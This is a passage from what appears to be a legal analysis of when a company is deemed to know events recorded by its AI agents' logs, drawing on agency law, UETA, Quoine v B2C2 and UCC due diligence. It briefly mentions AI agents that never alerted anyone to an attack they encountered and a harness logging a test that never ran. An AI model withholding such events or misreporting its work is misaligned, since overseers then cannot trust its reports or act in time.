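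That is a reasonable choice, since the orchestrator's operator knows where each subtask went first. But guidance cannot entitle the retailer to see the courier's logs, and the courier may have delegated its subtask further without telling anyone. The operator's task is therefore realistic only if contracts or laws require the other companies to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper evidence, and the "level of traceability" it requires is less than a full reconstruction.

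### Knowledge that passes from employee to employer

A company can know things only through people or systems that work for it, so the law has rules about whose knowledge counts as the company's. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, sets out the main rule in section 5.03. In this area of law, an agent is someone, such as an employee, who acts on behalf of another person or company, called the principal, and under its control.

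In dealings with third parties, a principal has legal notice of a fact if an agent knows it or has reason to know it and it is material to the agent's duties. This is true even if the agent never told the principal. There are exceptions if the agent is acting against the principal's interests or owes somebody else a duty of secrecy.

If a human clerk had looked up Ms Price's order and seen Mr Hall's name on it, the retailer would ordinarily have notice of that at 09:57, even if the clerk told no one. By the same rule, what OpenAI's on-call team learned about the message board on 27 June would ordinarily count as known to the company if it was material to the team's work, even if the company's leaders had not heard about it. This would not make OpenAI aware of the attack on Hugging Face, which had not happened yet.

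If the rule also applied to AI agents, OpenAI would have had notice of the message board and the attack almost at once. But the rule fits software badly for several reasons.

According to an official comment to the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it is an instrument of the person who uses it. The comment describes the position "at present", and courts could depart from it. A court that did so would have to explain how a program can agree to act for someone, which the legal definition of an agent requires.

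The rule also depends on the human agent's duty to pass on important information. It is usually fair to assume that an employee has done so, and an employer can discipline one who has not. None of OpenAI's agents is known to have alerted a person to the attack. An operator can instruct its agents to report certain events, but this does not give the software a legal duty.

Finally, it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". The mail agent's context held both customers' names. A human clerk with both names on the desk would have had reason to know that something was wrong, because a reasonable person would have noticed. No one has established what a reasonable model would infer from a long context. The harness may also have dropped the relevant text ten steps later, and it isn't obvious whether the company still counts as knowing what was in it.

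If software is only an instrument, a transcript is more like a document in the company's files, and the legal question is what the company's people knew or should have known about its contents. Security researchers sometimes obscure the difference between what software records and what people know, because they use "principal" in another sense. Surapani and colleagues, for example, count orchestrators and sub-agents as principals because each can hold and pass on permissions. That is useful for access control, but it doesn't give a sub-agent legal knowledge.

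Courts also disagree about adding together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court accepted that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. In 2010, another appeals court rejected this method for proving that a government contractor knowingly made false claims, because it could make a company liable even if no individual knew enough to do wrong. The first approach resembles Halpern and Moses's concept of distributed knowledge, and would be very demanding for a company with thousands of agents.

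### Messages that nobody has read

Under US law, a message between companies often counts as received even if nobody knows it has arrived. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, applies when parties have agreed to do business electronically. Under section 15, an electronic record is received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such records and can retrieve it from, in a form the system can process. The record counts as received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt".

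If the courier's agent tells the retailer's agent that an address does not exist, the retailer has received the warning once it enters the retailer's system, even if no employee has seen it. This is delivery, one of the four stages of observing. The rule places the risk of an unread message on the recipient, who chose the system and can check it, and treats the message much like an unopened letter.

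UETA is a weak precedent for treating all logged events as known. It determines when a record arrives but leaves the legal effect of that arrival to other law. It also concerns messages from an outside sender who needs to know when the message has taken effect, and an entry that a harness writes about its own run has no such sender. Under section 15, an automatic acknowledgement establishes that a record arrived but does not by itself establish that the content received was the content sent.

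### Quoine v B2C2

One of the few appeal decisions on what a company knew through its software comes from Singapore. The trading firm B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. Most offers disappeared from the market, and the exchange began to force some customers to sell. When B2C2's program found too few offers, it used its fallback price and sold ether at around 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

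Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had traded by mistake, believing they would pay close to the market price. Under the law of unilateral mistake, this argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known of the mistake. But no person at B2C2 knew of the trades when the programs made them.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the knowledge of the person who wrote B2C2's program. Because the program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing with the same input, the majority treated its conduct as the result of his choices. The question was whether he had known, or perhaps should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such buyers. The court considered what he knew up to the time of the trades. It found that he had included the price to protect against a failure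 of his own program's data, not to exploit mistaken buyers, and it upheld the contracts.

Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong. Under this approach, a company could not keep a windfall just because a machine had received it overnight.

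The majority's test is hard to apply to agents built on language models. Such a model is often not deterministic, and what it does depends on the provider that trained it, the operator that wrote its instructions, and the user or other agent that set the task. None of them wrote a rule for opening Mr Hall's order. If a court considered only what the retailer's developers knew before the run, a log showing that two agents had received the order would not affect the result. Under Mance's approach, the log would be important evidence of the circumstances that a reasonable person would have taken into account.

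Recent cases and scholarship have not settled the matter. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a US court accepted in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used it, and in 2025 allowed older applicants to pursue their claims together. But the agent in that theory is the company, not its software. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission of England and Wales treats legal tests of a person's state of mind as difficult to apply to autonomous systems, but proposes no reform. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly for software that acts very fast and makes decisions people cannot interpret. This is also a reason to be cautious about rules that assume an employer can find out what its agents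 know.

### Should a logged event count as known?

The best argument for treating a logged event as known is that companies should not be able to avoid knowing about events by automating. If a clerk's discovery counts against the retailer, it seems unfair to let the retailer escape this by replacing the clerk with software that keeps a much better record. The retailer also chose the agents, controls the log and can search it easily, while Mr Hall cannot. A strict rule would give companies a reason to build alerts and have someone read them.

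The main objection to counting every log entry as known is that storing information is very different from knowing it. METR's team had to leave most of the reading for one incident to an AI model, which made mistakes. Reporting deadlines would often expire before anyone could have found the relevant entry, and companies afraid of missing a deadline would send authorities many hasty reports. A company could even be treated as knowing something false, since a harness can record a test that never ran.

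A strict rule could also penalize companies for keeping good records, because a company that logged everything would legally know everything, while one that logged only tool names would know very little. Mandatory logging would reduce this incentive to log less, but the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and don't specify most of what the logs must contain.

US commercial law offers a compromise. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation has notice of a fact for a given transaction once the fact reaches the person handling it, or when it would have reached that person if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence here means reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and reasonable compliance with them. The section was not written for AI incidents, but courts and regulators could apply the same idea. For the email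 to Ms Price, the rules would lead to different times:

| Approach | When the retailer would count as knowing |
|---|---|
| Every logged event is known | 09:57:10, when the harness logs the lookup |
| Restatement, if the records agent were a human clerk | 09:57:10, or as soon as the clerk had reason to know that the order was Mr Hall's |
| Due diligence | When a reasonable routine would have brought the mismatch to a responsible employee |
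| EU data-protection guidance | When the retailer is reasonably certain of the breach, probably soon after someone reads Ms Price's complaint |

The due-diligence approach seems the fairest for agents. It does not treat a company as having read millions of log entries, but it also does not let the company gain time by ignoring its own alerts. Reasonable diligence would depend on the risk. The retailer might not need a person to review every lookup, but it could easily run a routine that compares the name on an order with the recipient's name before an email goes out. In the credit example, the retailer should not leave a monitor's alert from 1 March unaddressed until 1 May, so a court could fix the retailer's awareness at a few days after the alert. A similar test could be useful in cases like the Medicare portal, where weeks passed between discovery and notice.

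The approach would create uncertainty, because companies and courts would have to argue about which routines were reasonable in a field where practices change every few months. It also requires evidence that few logs now contain, such as how quickly staff normally respond to a monitor's alert.
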